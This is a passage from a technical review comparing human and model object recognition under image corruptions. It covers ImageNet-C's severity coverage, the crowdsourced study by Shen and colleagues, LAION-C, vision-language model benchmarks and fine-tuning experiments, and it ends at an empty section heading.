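The study covered 14 corruptions. Eight are among ImageNet-C's main 15: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; defocus, glass and motion blur; brightness; and frost. Gaussian blur is one of ImageNet-C's extra corruptions. Plain blur, median blur, colour jitter and a shift of hue and saturation come from Albumentations, a software library for altering images, and uniform noise comes from the 2018 Tübingen study. Ten of the 14 are noises or blurs. The study did not include snow, fog, low contrast or JPEG compression.

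Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the 16-category task from Tübingen, with the same 200-millisecond exposure and a noise mask. They kept only participants who passed a qualification test and hidden checks for careless answers. This left about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on clean ones.

In Tübingen, a few observers each judged many images. The crowdsourced study instead used a much larger group, with each person giving only about 16 answers on average. Its results therefore describe the group's average, not individual observers, and one unusual observer has hardly any influence on that average.

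The study is less precise than one might expect from the number of participants. The 70,000 answers amount to about 5,000 per corruption, or 125 for each of 40 bins if they are spread evenly. For an accuracy near 50%, 125 independent answers give a standard error of about 4.5 points. Fitting a smooth curve across the bins reduces this error, but the answers are not fully independent, which increases it. About five people judged each image, and a confusing photograph is hard for most of them.

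Participants also used their own screens, with uncontrolled viewing distance and lighting. These conditions probably lowered human accuracy, so they can't easily explain why people did better than models. They could have contributed to the results at extreme severities, where some models did better than people. The checks on participants had the opposite effect, raising average human accuracy by removing inattentive people.

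### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Before comparing models with people, Shen and colleagues checked how much of the range of visual change ImageNet-C covers. They counted a bin in that range as covered if it held at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Share of the range that ImageNet-C covers (%) | Share that the new test set covers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
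| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100 |
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100 |

ImageNet-C covers between a third and three-fifths of the range, even though it has five times as many images per corruption (250,000 versus 50,000). Its images cluster around its five parameter values. With defocus blur, for example, no image has a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8.

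These figures are all multiples of 1/39, although the preprint describes 40 bins. This is probably because the rule for sorting images multiplies visual change by 39 and rounds down. The fortieth bin therefore receives only images with a visual change of exactly 1, so there are effectively 39 bins. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

The new test set covers only 59% of the severity range for shot noise and 64% for impulse noise, because random parameters seldom produce small amounts of these noises. The spline fills in the missing low-severity part of each curve from the known accuracy on clean images. This is reasonable if accuracy barely changes under slight noise, but that part of the curve rests more on this assumption than on measurement.

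Testing only part of the severity range can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A is 90% correct on the milder half of the range and 40% correct on the harsher half, while model B scores 70% and 50%. A benchmark that contains only the harsher half ranks B first, by 50% to 40%. Averaged over the full range, A is ahead by 65% to 60%.

The results for Gaussian noise were similar. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian noise images with a visual change below 0.5. SIN, which was trained only on repainted photographs, was more accurate on ImageNet-C than a related network trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs, but it had a lower VCR. SIN probably loses its advantage on lightly corrupted images because they resemble ordinary photographs. Two versions of NoisyMix, a training method that blends images and adds noise, scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, but one had a clearly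 higher VCR.

These reversals show that results at a few fixed severities can be misleading about the whole range. ImageNet-C's ranking may still be right for some purposes. For example, a developer who expects heavy noise from a camera used at night may care more about the harsher half of the range.

### Where models fell short and where they led

Shen and colleagues compared people with models ranging from AlexNet to DINOv2-giant, which led the ImageNet-C ranking at the time. The preprint's text counts 21 models, but its table lists 19. The text seems to count two vision transformers twice, once among 11 supervised models and once among three vision transformers, so 19 is probably correct. The abstract of the version published in 2025 at WACV, a computer vision conference, also reports 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants but doesn't give the number of models. The detailed figures here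 come from the preprint.

No model matched human accuracy across the whole range of severity for any of the 14 corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, the three closest were DINOv2-giant, the vision transformer DeiT-B, and a large, adversarially trained ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network). All three were more accurate than people when visual change exceeded 0.85 and less accurate at lower values.

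The models' lead over people at extreme severity suggests that noise destroys the information people use before it destroys everything a network can use. That lead varied with the kind of noise. When visual change exceeded 0.8, models did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, while human performance did not differ significantly between the two. Most of the models' leads over people were tiny, though, and having so few human answers per bin makes any single lead uncertain.

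Uniform noise also shows why the study needs two indices. DeiT-B had a higher HMRI but a lower MRSI than DeiT-S, a smaller version of the same network. DeiT-B was more accurate and closer to people up to a visual change of 0.8, but beyond that its accuracy dropped well below that of DeiT-S. A single average would not show that DeiT-B is the better choice for mild noise and DeiT-S for severe noise.

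Models did better on prediction consistency. The same three models had an HMRI of 1 under Gaussian noise, so they matched or exceeded human consistency at every degree of visual change. However, the comparison favours models. No participant saw both the clean and the corrupted version of an image, a precaution against answering from memory that Hu and colleagues also took. Human consistency therefore measures whether different people give the same answer for the two versions, whereas model consistency measures whether a single model does.

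The difference matters even without corruption. If two people are each correct on 95% of clean images and make their mistakes independently, they give the same answer only about 90% of the time. A model's consistency on an unchanged image is 100% by definition. This explains why every model, including AlexNet, scored higher than people on consistency when Gaussian noise was slight. The top three models' HMRI of 1 is therefore weaker evidence of human-level robustness than it seems.

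High consistency is not always good either, because a model that repeats its mistakes is consistent. DeiT-B was more accurate under Gaussian noise than the ConvNeXt but less consistent, meaning that it changed its answers more often.

The largest remaining gap between humans and models was for blur, though this seems to describe the stronger models better than the weaker ones. For the standard ResNet-50, the difference between the human and model areas is larger for frost (0.38) than for glass blur (0.35) or median blur (0.31).

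Shen and colleagues also call vision transformers the most promising architecture, because the three models they classed as vision transformers came closest to people across the corruptions. Their evidence is weak. One of the three best models under Gaussian noise was convolutional, and the study's CLIP model, which is also a vision transformer, was not among the best. The models also differed in training data and training method, and architecture had no significant effect of its own in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues.

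### Is the gap larger than earlier studies found?

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best models beat people on 11 of 12 manipulations. Shen and colleagues contrast this with their result and attribute the difference to covering the full range of severity. Wider coverage probably contributes, but the two studies differ in other ways that would also enlarge the gap.

The two studies may disagree partly because they hold models to different standards. The 2021 comparison averaged accuracy over severities, whereas a model reaches an HMRI of 1 only if it at least matches people at every severity. A model that is 2 points behind people over four-fifths of the range and 20 points ahead over the rest has higher average accuracy than people, but its HMRI is still below 1. The best models can therefore beat people on average even if no model matches people over the whole range. Since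 most leads in the newer study were tiny, this difference probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

The choice of corruptions also matters. In 2021, people still outperformed the models on only one manipulation, low-pass filtering, which is a form of blur. The two studies' results agree on blur, but blurs make up six of the 14 corruptions in the newer study and only one of the 12 in the older one. The studies also tested different models. The newer one does not include Noisy Student, which had the highest accuracy in 2021.

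A direct test would calculate the gap between the same people and models twice, once over the severities that ImageNet-C covers and once over the full range. Without that test, the evidence supports the narrower claim that models that do well on average can still be behind people over much of the range, especially under blur. This claim is limited to these corruptions and to the average person.

### Which severities should count

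VCR gives each tenth of the scale the same weight, although light frost might form on an outdoor camera every winter morning and near-total frost only once in its life. A high VCR therefore does not guarantee high accuracy in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich's earlier definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs. Shen and colleagues also allow for unequal weights, and suggest favouring heavy snow for a system in the Arctic, but all their results use equal weights.

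Equal weights also let the most severe corruptions influence the result, though there may be little to measure at those levels. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* reports that people were reliably above chance in only 54 of the 65 conditions in the Tübingen data. When a model outperforms people who are guessing, the image must still contain usable information, but the model would not necessarily be a better substitute for a person at any task people can do.

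The same study proposes a scale based on human accuracy instead of image quality. It converts accuracy to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer) and defines the score of a condition as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where the first two terms are the mean log-odds on distorted and undistorted images, and *s* is the standard deviation between observers on undistorted ones. Suppose people average log-odds of 3 on clean images, which is about 95% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A condition in which they are 50% correct has log-odds of 0 and a score of −6. Sorting the 65 conditions and the undistorted images by this score produced four groups, and the most extreme group consisted of the conditions in which people were at chance. A tester could leave these out.

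A severity scale based on human accuracy works for rotation as well as noise because it makes no assumptions about how a corruption alters pixels. It would rate colour jitter and defocus blur as equally severe only when people found them equally hard. But it requires human data for every condition before any model can be placed on it, and the Tübingen data include only four observers per condition. Measuring visual change requires only the clean and corrupted images, so software can score millions of them without human participants. It also lets researchers find that people cope better with one corruption than another at the same visual change. A scale based on human accuracy can't show this because it defines equally difficult conditions as equally severe.

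## Tests of recent models on familiar and unfamiliar corruptions

When most models were trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, ImageNet-C's corruptions were largely new to them. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including plenty that are blurry, grainy or heavily compressed. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect exposure to the corruptions rather than an ability to generalise. Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and built a test set, LAION-C, from corruptions they expected to be rare even on the web. The best models matched or beat the best people on LAION-C, which seems to contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that people did better than models on common corruptions.

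### Have models already seen ImageNet-C's corruptions?

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or how much a model learns from them.

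ImageNet-C has also become less useful for telling good models apart. On a 16-category version of it, recent models' scores level off, while their LAION-C scores vary widely. A high score can mean that a model generalises well or that the test is familiar. Li and colleagues argue that if the same models do much worse on another test, that test is probably further from what they learned. However, LAION-C could also be harder because it destroys more of each image.

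Their third piece of evidence does not depend on accuracy. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how different two collections of images are. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the distance compares the features' averages and spread:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

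where *μ* is the average feature list of a collection and *Σ* is its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary, separately and together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 give a distance of 3² + 2², or 13. Using features from a CLIP-trained vision transformer, Li and colleagues found a distance of about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

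LAION-C is therefore less like web images overall. However, the distance describes whole collections, so it can miss rare images. If one LAION image in a thousand were noisy, the averages would hardly change, but a model would have 400,000 noisy examples to learn from. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, so LAION-C's corruptions are only relatively unfamiliar.

The evidence makes exposure very likely but doesn't show how much of a good score it explains. ImageNet-C scores also still predict performance on LAION-C fairly well. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If no scores are tied, the two benchmarks rank 83% of model pairs in the same order.

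### The design of LAION-C

| Corruption | Effect | Mildest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour | Tile size 4 | Tile size 28 |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and offsets the colours | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the image width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent lines in the local colour | 224 columns | 60 columns |
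| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of grid cells in a checkerboard pattern | Change of 50 | Change of 150–255 |

Li and colleagues chose these six corruptions after early tests in which models handled simpler distortions well. This should have made the test harder for models. But they also wanted images that challenge people, not only images on which people excel, and that could have favored the models. They chose the five severity levels so that accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to chance for either people or a medium-sized vision transformer.

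Two of the six fit the definition of a corruption only loosely, because they hide most of the object, although the correct label does not change. Stickers hide about 66% of it at the mildest setting and 92% at the strongest, and geometric shapes hide 62% to 93%.

The test set starts from 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 in each of 16 categories. Li and colleagues had already removed by hand any photograph that showed objects from two categories. Applying six corruptions at five severities to each photograph produces 131,040 test images.

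Of the 20 students recruited for the human experiment, one was excluded after reporting extreme tiredness. The other 19 each judged 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. They sat in a dark cabin with their heads on a chin rest, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. They earned a bonus for every block of 60 images in which their accuracy exceeded 90%.

Each person saw five blocks of one corruption and five of another, so only about six people were tested on each corruption. Because nobody was tested on every corruption, the "best human observer" in the results combines the highest individual score on each one. Each of these scores comes from about 300 images, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the highest of six scores is usually partly due to luck.

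Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, from older ResNets to EVA, a family of large vision transformers. They also gave 48,000 of the images to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 vision-language models from OpenAI and Google.

### Accuracy on each corruption

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. In every row but the last, the best vision model is whichever did best on that corruption. In the last row, it is a single network, EVA-G.

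| Corruption | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
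| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

The models' overall lead comes almost entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On mosaics the best person was 4.4 points ahead of the best model, and on glitched images the two were level. People also beat every model at the strongest setting of vertical lines. Most models did much worse than the best one on these corruptions. Of the 16 vision models whose scores Li and colleagues list, only four beat the average person on mosaics and only two on glitched images. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini beat the average person on either corruption.

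Among the corruptions that leave the object uncovered, the models' lead over the best person was largest on the luminance checkerboard, at 35 points. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers do well here because they divide an image into patches and can adjust to light and dark regions separately. That can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt-XXL, a large convolutional network, also beat the best person, scoring 77.4%.

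The models' success on stickers is more doubtful, because at high severities the stickers hide nearly the whole object. Li and colleagues think that some models recognise the image from the background still showing. Answering "boat" because water is visible is a good use of the image, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a damaged boat.

Training may also have prepared some models for stickers. The EVA and BEiT models are trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images, a method called masked image modelling. The four on the list scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while none of the other 12 vision models scored above 24.6%, which is below the average human score. The objection to ImageNet-C therefore applies here to some extent. This training did not help the two BEiT models with geometric shapes, on which they scored only about 11%.

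The scores for shapes and stickers may be unreliable. For one large vision transformer, the paper's main results give 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but the model's scores at each severity average about 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers. The two sets of figures agree for the other four corruptions. The checkerboard result is therefore more reliable evidence that models can outperform people on unfamiliar corruptions.

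### Why Shen and colleagues found people ahead

Shen and colleagues found that no model matched average human accuracy over the whole range of severity for any of 14 common corruptions. This seems odd alongside the LAION-C results, because models trailed people on blur and noise, which the models had probably seen in training, but beat them on checkerboards, which the models had probably never seen. However, people also have practice with blur and dim light, while hardly anyone has had to recognize an object covered by 600 stickers.

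The two studies also differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Shen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 14 common ones, ten of them noise or blur | Six artificial ones |
| Models | 19, including DINOv2-giant and a small CLIP model | 58 vision models, including EVA and large CLIP models, and two vision-language chatbots |
| Human standard | Average of a large online group | Best of about six students on each corruption |
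| Severity | Equal weight for every degree of visual change | Equal weight for five chosen levels |
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds, then a mask | 2.5 seconds |

Viewing time can't explain the disagreement. The LAION-C observers did worse against the models even though they had more time, which should have helped them. Shen and colleagues' participants outperformed the models with far less time, and their lead might have been larger with more.

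The human standard can't explain it either. Li and colleagues compared models with the best-performing people. If they had used the average person, the best model would have been ahead on all six corruptions.

The choice of models probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. Shen and colleagues tested a small CLIP model that divides images into coarse 32-pixel patches. A similar model scored 36.4% on LAION-C, well below the average person, while a larger CLIP model scored 57.8%. Older networks did worse than people in both studies; a ResNet-50 scored 19.9% on LAION-C. But Shen and colleagues also tested the much stronger DINOv2-giant, which still did worse than people over part of the range.

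Severity also affects the comparison, because giving severe images more weight favours models. People averaged 47% on LAION-C, while their accuracy areas for median blur, glass blur and frost in the other study work out at 81% to 84%, so LAION-C contains a much larger share of images that people can't recognise. Even in Shen and colleagues' data, the best models beat people on the most severe noise.

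But weighting can't explain the checkerboard result. A model that averages 98.6% over five levels must score at least 93% on each, so people couldn't be far ahead under any weighting.

The type of corruption is probably the most important difference. Shen and colleagues found the largest remaining gap on blur, and LAION-C contains no blur. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* also finds that people often outperform models on strongly blurred images that are still recognisable. It covers newer models, but its human data come from the 2021 Tübingen study, so it is not independent confirmation.

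The two findings are therefore compatible. People still seem to outperform models on blur and on moderately severe common corruptions. The best models outperform people when an image has uneven lighting or when objects cover much of it, and they do about as well as the best people when a corruption scrambles local detail. Testing the same people and models on both sets of corruptions would show whether the type of corruption accounts for most of the difference.

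### Vision-language models on degraded pictures

Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture as well as classify it, so recent benchmarks test a wider range of tasks. *VLM-RobustBench* measures question answering on corrupted images. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can name the corruption. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition of objects drawn in fragments, mostly with ordinary vision models but also with GPT-4o. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find words, animals and faces hidden in pictures.

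| Source | Task | Human participants | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLM-RobustBench* | Answer questions about corrupted images | None | 11 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Name a corruption and its severity | 3 | 18 |
| Lonnqvist and colleagues | Recognise fragmented objects | 50, plus 10 in a control experiment | Over 1,000 |
| Pu and colleagues | Identify hidden or transformed targets | 7 | 11 |

*VLM-RobustBench* applies 42 corruptions, each at three severities, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down. It uses questions from the existing tests MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

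Most mild corruptions did little harm, but a few were very damaging. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of mild corruptions lowered accuracy on MMBench by no more than one point. Mild glass blur reduced it by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for severe darkening. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling (changing the image's resolution) and from stretching. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity.

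The benchmark's severity levels, like ImageNet-C's, are not matched across corruptions, so the glass blur result, which the paper calls a severity paradox, is less surprising than it sounds. The benchmark also had no human participants, so it can't show whether these weaknesses are specific to models or whether people might struggle with severe resampling too.

Its most useful idea is to compare each loss with how much a model needs the picture in the first place. Many questions are answerable from the text alone. The benchmark therefore measures visual gain, the difference between accuracy with a clean picture and with none, and divides the loss from a corruption by it:

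$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy without images}}$$

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 90.2% on MMBench with clean pictures and 42.0% without pictures, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The most harmful mild corruption lowers its score by 8.3 points, or 17% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, the largest drop from a mild corruption is smaller, at 5.2 points, but it is 46% of a visual gain of only 11.4 points.

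A model's answers can also change in ways that accuracy doesn't show. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 19 corruptions and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence less reliable. The researchers chose images on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so these effects are probably weaker on ordinary images.

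In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) gave models chemistry and mathematics questions with blurred, low-contrast, cropped or rotated images. They found that accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict how robust a model was to these changes.

The effect of blur depends heavily on the task. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash exactly copied 167 of 170 diagrams, both when they were clean and when they were strongly blurred. JPEG compression reduced the number to 153 at a moderate setting and 160 at a stronger one. A second run on the clean diagrams gave 170, so differences of a few diagrams mean little. Only the drop to 153 was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

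Product photographs gave a very different result. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how image quality affects captions, blur lowered the odds of a correct caption from a GPT model by 93.8%. If the model captioned 90% of clear photographs correctly (odds of nine to one), this drop would leave it correct on about 36% of blurred ones. Product labels often have small print that blur makes unreadable, while a diagram's lines and large labels may stay legible.

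### Recent comparisons with people

The experiment by Lonnqvist and colleagues is closest in design to the Tübingen studies. Fifty people in a darkened laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose which of 12 categories it belonged to. The pictures showed everyday objects without backgrounds, reduced to fragments of their outlines. Half of the participants saw dots and half saw short line segments that followed the outline. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum.

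People recognised the objects about 50% of the time when shown 35% of the fragments. Most models scored barely above chance (8.3%), even though they recognised the complete objects well. Training a new final layer on 120 fragmented pictures helped, but the average model remained well behind people. Unlike most models, GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without extra training.

The order of the pictures may have helped people somewhat. They saw the same 48 objects repeatedly, starting with the fewest fragments, and could have learned which objects to expect. Lonnqvist and colleagues checked for this in a control experiment with ten more people.

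Training set size was the best predictor of model accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. Models that gained more from line segments than from dots also tended to do better on ImageNet-C, with a correlation of 0.67 across 50 models. Joining broken outlines may therefore help with ordinary corruptions too, although a correlation can't establish this.

These results contrast with those on LAION-C, where the best models did better than people when stickers covered most of an object but left some background visible. The images here had no background, colour or texture for models to rely on, and most failed.

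Goyal and colleagues instead tested whether models can identify which of 27 distortions an image contains and how severe it is. On their 13,500 four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions, and their majority answer was correct 65.7% of the time, slightly above the best model's score.

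That human lead depends on how people's answers are scored. The majority score leaves out 23 images on which no two people agreed. Counting those as wrong would reduce the score to about 60%, slightly below the best model. The fairer comparison with a single model is the average individual, who scored 60.2%, about the same as the best model.

People and models found different distortions difficult. People identified the artefacts of noise-removal software 83.3% of the time, while models averaged 26.2%, although the human test averaged only nine or ten images per distortion. Both groups were better at naming the type of distortion than judging its severity. Naming a distortion is a separate skill from recognising the object in a distorted image, so a model could correctly report "Gaussian blur, level 4" and still mistake a blurred dog for a cat.

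The newest comparison of people and models, by Pu and colleagues, appeared in November 2026. Its images include animals made of typed symbols, sparse black-and-white patches, mirrored text and words concealed in landscapes. Seven people identified 66.4% of a sample of the targets, while 11 vision-language models averaged 18.7% and the best reached 29.7%. The same models averaged 78.4% on ordinary animal photographs, so they could generally recognise the animals. However, the designers had removed images whose targets people could not recognise and made no similar check for models, so the comparison favours people.

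None of these three experiments tests how well people and models recognise objects in blurred, noisy or frosted photographs. No direct comparison of this kind appears to exist for the strongest models of 2026, so the finding that people handle blur better than models is well supported only for older models.

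## Training experiments on how much of the gap exposure removes

A model may misclassify a blurred photograph because the blur has removed the details that identify the object, or because the model never learned to use the details that remain. Researchers can test this by training a model on corrupted images and testing it on new ones. If accuracy rises, the images contained usable information. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, or different training might have worked. Where people outperform a model, the information must be there, and training experiments can test whether a network can learn to use it and how much training that takes.

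### Networks trained on one distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs from the 16 categories, about a fifth of ImageNet. They trained one copy on ordinary colour photographs and eight others on photographs with a single manipulation each, such as blur, low contrast or uniform noise. The manipulations covered the same range of strengths in training as in testing.

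These specialised networks were much more accurate than people on the manipulations they had trained on. At a uniform noise width of 0.35, people were about 46% correct, while the network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. A standard network can therefore extract more information from a noisy image than people do in 200 milliseconds.

The benefit of training on one manipulation hardly transferred to others, where it sometimes helped slightly and sometimes made performance worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise stayed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on more types of image did not solve the problem. Two further networks, trained on every type except one of the two noises, did well on everything in their training but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where chance is 6.25%.

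However, each transfer test used a single severity, and the one for uniform noise was harsh, with a width of 0.35. In the group's 2017 study, ordinary networks fell to 46% accuracy at widths of 0.06 to 0.10. A network that learned to tolerate twice as much noise as before could still have scored near chance at 0.35. The experiment shows that transfer fell far short of human performance, but it can't rule out smaller gains.

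### Brief retraining on common corruptions

Shen and colleagues took networks that were already trained and adjusted all their parameters using about 12,000 corrupted images, which they generated from ImageNet's training photographs. They usually made about five passes through these images, or roughly 60,000 image presentations, which is less than a twentieth of a single pass through ImageNet.

The table shows how retraining changed HMRI, the share of human performance that a model reproduces. The last column gives the proportion of the gap between the original HMRI and 1 that retraining removed.

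| Corruption | Model | HMRI before | HMRI after | Shortfall removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | ResNet-50 | 0.635 | 0.828 | 53 |
| Median blur | SIN | 0.624 | 0.774 | 40 |
| Glass blur | ResNet-50 | 0.569 | 0.770 | 47 |
| Glass blur | SIN | 0.407 | 0.687 | 47 |
| Frost | ResNet-50 | 0.521 | 0.690 | 35 |
| Frost | SIN | 0.512 | 0.625 | 23 |

A small amount of training removed about half of ResNet-50's shortfall on the two blurs and a third of it on frost. The rest may reflect a limit of the network or the short training, which Shen and colleagues intended only as a demonstration. They did not retrain comparison networks on clean images for the same time, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself.

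Shen and colleagues conclude that retraining helps even models already optimised for ImageNet-C's corruptions. The table doesn't support this, because ResNet-50 was trained on ordinary photographs and SIN on repainted ones, rather than on those corruptions.

### Fine-tuning on LAION-C

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with their six artificial LAION-C corruptions applied. They did this to check that the corruptions had not made images impossible to recognise.

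| Corruption | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Best person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 |

Accuracy also rose on stickers and geometric shapes, the two corruptions for which the paper gives conflicting starting scores. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

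The largest gains were at high severities. At the strongest setting of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so nearly all of those images still contained enough information for a correct answer. On the strongest mosaics, accuracy rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%. Li and colleagues think these images may be too degraded to recognise reliably, but that more careful fine-tuning might improve the result.

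The experiment also shows that people left much of the information unused, but they had no chance to learn the corruptions beforehand. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the warm-up so that participants would not adapt to those in the test. The "after" column therefore compares a model trained on the corruptions with people who had not practised on them.

Li and colleagues do not recommend this training as a way to make models robust. They think the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people would not use but that happen to work for these corruptions. Training on LAION-C would also make its corruptions familiar, when the benchmark is meant to test models on unfamiliar ones. Another vision transformer scored 98.6% on the checkerboard without any such training, so the fine-tuned scores can't strictly be the upper bound for ordinary models that Li and colleagues describe.

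### Why training helps with some corruptions and not others

Developers rarely know which corruptions a model will meet, so they often train it on randomly altered copies of images, a method called data augmentation. They leave ImageNet-C's corruptions out of training, as the benchmark's protocol specifies. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this precaution is not enough.

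In a small demonstration, networks were trained on different image alterations and tested on motion blur, which none of them had seen. Shifting, shearing and rotating the training images helped, while changing their colours did not. The training method overlaid altered copies of an image on one another, and several slightly shifted copies look much like a blur, so the networks that improved had in effect trained on the test corruption.

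To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues described each alteration by the average change it causes in the features of a network trained on ordinary images. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \right\rVert$$

where *A* is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces, *f*(*a*) is the feature change from one of them and *f̄*<sub>c</sub> is the corruption's average feature change. Only the closest alteration counts. Suppose the features are a single number, the corruption lies at 0 and a method produces alterations at 0.1, 5 and 9. The distance is 0.1, although the method's average is 4.7.

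Mintun and colleagues used the minimum because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They then tested 512 combinations of nine basic alterations on a benchmark of small images. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

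This suggests that some progress on ImageNet-C came from augmentations that happen to resemble its corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that lie far from ImageNet-C's in the same feature space, including sparkles, ripples of refracted light and several patterned noises. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training had about the same error rate on both benchmarks.

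| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) | Gain over standard training, in points (ImageNet-C / dissimilar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 / 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 / 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 / 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 / 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 / 9.4 |

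Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost almost all of its advantage. AugMix, which blends several kinds of alteration, scored nearly the same on ImageNet-C but kept more than half of its advantage. Broad methods probably transfer better because they are more likely to produce something close to a new corruption.

Five models that rely mainly on other sources of robustness, such as larger training sets or different architectures, showed no consistent loss on the second benchmark, so it was not simply harder. However, the distance measure can also fail. It gives a large distance between one of the new noises and impulse noise, although the two are alike in concept and every augmentation method improved accuracy on the new noise. Mintun and colleagues call their measure "perceptual", but they computed it from a network's features and did not ask people which corruptions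 look alike.

### Training with blur

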